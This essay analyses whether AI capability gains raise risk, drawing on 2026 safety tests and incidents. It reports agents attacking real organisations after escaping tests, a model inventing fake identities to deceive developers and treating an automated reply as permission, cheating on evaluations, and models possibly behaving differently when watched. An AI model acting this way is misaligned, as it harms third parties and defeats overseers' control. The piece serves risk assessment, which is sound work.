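Some AI companies have made rules that depend on what a model can do, because they can't wait for a disaster to find out whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical levels for several dangerous capabilities. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model reaches Critical in computer security if it can discover unknown flaws in hardened systems and turn them into working attacks by itself, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

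OpenAI first treated a model as High in this field in February 2026. In August, while it was still developing Astra, it tightened its controls because the model might be Critical. OpenAI says these controls include isolated testing, restricted network access, stronger protection against theft of the model, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can interrupt risky actions. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and held back a large training run until 28 August. It later judged that Astra had reached Critical, and released it with further safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.

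When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against theft of the model and against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy then in force required these protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule it out.

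These rules contradict the decoupling claim. Under them, a gain in capability is a reason to expect more risk unless someone acts to reduce it. A defender of the claim could reply that the companies do act, and their safeguards may indeed grow as fast as their models' abilities. But the company that wants to sell the model also decides whether it has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

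### Whether newer models are more inclined to attack

In September 2026 AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models in a simulated internet. It gave each model a security exercise and counted how often the model completed a supply chain attack that nobody had requested, tampering with software that other people would later install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

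AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets outside them. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This would be serious misconduct in a human employee, though the manager who set up the reply might also be at fault.

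The percentages measure ability as well as inclination, because a model has to be good at hacking to complete an attack. Suppose both models had attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 97 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 21 per cent. Astra would then have completed attacks in about 29 per cent of runs and Sol in about 6 per cent, even though both were equally inclined to attack. But AISI says that Astra carried out a range of unapproved attack activities, not just complete attacks, at a higher rate than Sol. Inclination therefore probably explains part of the gap, though we can't work out how much from the completed attacks alone.

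OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about the same two models. It ran them through more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI reports that Astra, the newer model, produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol. It concludes that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, but says it is also harder to monitor.

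Both findings can be true. Imagine that one task in 100 gives a model a tempting opportunity to break the rules.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in ordinary tasks | 2% | 1% |
| Misbehaves in tempting tasks | 6% | 29% |
| Misbehaves in all tasks together | 2.0% | 1.3% |

In this invented example, the newer model is safer on average but much more dangerous in the rare cases that may matter most. OpenAI's figure corresponds roughly to the bottom row. AISI based its simulation on failures in earlier incidents, so its result is closer to the middle row. Socket, which sells protection against supply chain attacks, complained that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings. The technical document published with it included them, but a customer who read only the announcement would have seen only the reassuring results.

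AISI thinks the test's main limitation is that a model may notice signs of a simulation and behave differently. It might behave better because it suspects somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Researchers have found that safety scores can mislead. In "Safetywashing" (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared language models' scores on safety tests with a single measure of their general ability. Scores on many of the tests, including a well-known test of truthfulness, rose with general ability. A company could therefore advertise progress in safety when it had only made its model more capable, a practice the paper calls safetywashing. Other scores got worse as models became more capable, notably on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

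In most of those tests, models answered questions. Testers now rely more on watching what AI agents do in realistic tasks, as AISI and OpenAI did with Astra. This avoids part of the problem Ren and colleagues found, because a model doesn't get a good score just by knowing the right answer. But capable agents can also cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

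### Incidents during testing

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal security test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI says that Astra was not among the models involved.

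On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. A testing environment run by another company was misconfigured, which left it connected to the open internet.

AISI then found that its own tests had gone wrong in July. It had run seven models 122 times against simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, it counted 19 unapproved actions directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks as the target and listed several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

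The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had also disabled the safeguards. He quotes AISI's technical report, in which AISI said it knew of no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI responded with new network controls and monitoring that should stop such agents in real time.

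None of the three organisations wanted its agents to attack a real target. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how dangerous their models were, and AISI exists to do such testing. These incidents therefore support the argument that good intentions don't guarantee harmless behaviour. They are weaker evidence that AI systems have hostile aims of their own, because people had told the agents to hack something and they went after targets nobody had approved. A less capable model with the same instructions and internet connection would probably have failed to break into anything.

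Better precautions could probably have prevented at least two of these incidents, those at Anthropic and AISI, which should reassure people who think the danger lies in careless management. But these testers were looking for dangerous behaviour and knew more about it than almost any ordinary company that uses AI agents.

### Harm outside the laboratory

The known damage from these incidents was modest, and there is no public evidence that anybody was injured. A company is still harmed when an agent breaks into its servers, because its staff must at least find out what the agent did. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened non-public files.

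Criminals and hostile states use AI to do harm deliberately, and that harm may be larger. On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British benefits and pensions, announced that some of its online services were down, and it later confirmed a cyberattack. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack appeared to have been "enabled by" AI tools, but the government named no tool and investigators had not finished their work. DWP says regular payments continued and that it has no evidence of lost customer data.

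The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Many attackers use programs that let an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools, choose the next step and try again when something fails. Some of these programs began as legitimate software for testing a company's defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* says the attacks rely on basic weaknesses such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC says they did not let attackers do anything new. Organisations with weak security that nobody previously bothered to attack may therefore now be attacked.

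The NCSC's yearly totals don't show a general increase in serious attacks, at least until the end of August.

| Year | Incidents the NCSC handled | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|
| To about September 2025 | 429 | Nearly half |
| To August 2026 | 337 | 80 |

The earlier figures come from TechRepublic's *'A Call to Arms' as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) and the later ones from ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. If the NCSC counted the same way both times, incidents fell by about a fifth and nationally significant ones by more than half, during a year in which AI became far better at hacking. The NCSC may have changed how it selects or classifies cases, and the second year ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that it reported. Still, these totals are surprising if one expects serious harm to rise in step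 with capability.

### Why incident counts can mislead

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on several things besides how the models behave:

reported incidents = agent runs × share of runs with an incident × share of incidents reported

Suppose companies run ten times as many agents as they did a year earlier, each run is half as likely to go wrong, and closer monitoring doubles the share of incidents that people notice and disclose.

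| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 10 million |
| Runs with an incident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 500 |
| Share reported | 25% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 25 | 250 |

Suppose the number of AI agents grows tenfold, each agent causes half as many incidents on average, and the share of incidents that get reported doubles. Actual incidents would rise fivefold and reported incidents tenfold. A newspaper could truthfully report the tenfold rise, and the developer could truthfully say that its agents had become twice as safe. The growing number of agents is a reason not to conclude that each agent has become more inclined to do harm, but the additional incidents would still hurt people.

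Self-reporting can also distort comparisons between companies. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that never looks, and may seem more reckless when it publishes them. Public lists have a different problem, because they can include hazards as well as actual harm. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes a product launch. A launch can create a hazard, but anyone who counted the monitor's entries as cases of harm would count this one too.

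The main caveat about the laboratory results is that safeguards were disabled. Astra's 29.2 per cent overstates how often customers' copies would attack people, because OpenAI's filters should block most such attempts. It may be closer to what would happen if somebody stole the model, or if a developer released an equally capable one for download and users removed its protections. AISI's July tests do provide a proper rate, about 8 per cent (10 bad runs in 122), because AISI counted all the runs. But those were hacking exercises with the safeguards off and the internet on, so the rate for an agent that books flights or settles insurance claims could be thousands of times lower. Estimating that rate would require companies to publish how many agents they run and how many of those runs anybody checks.
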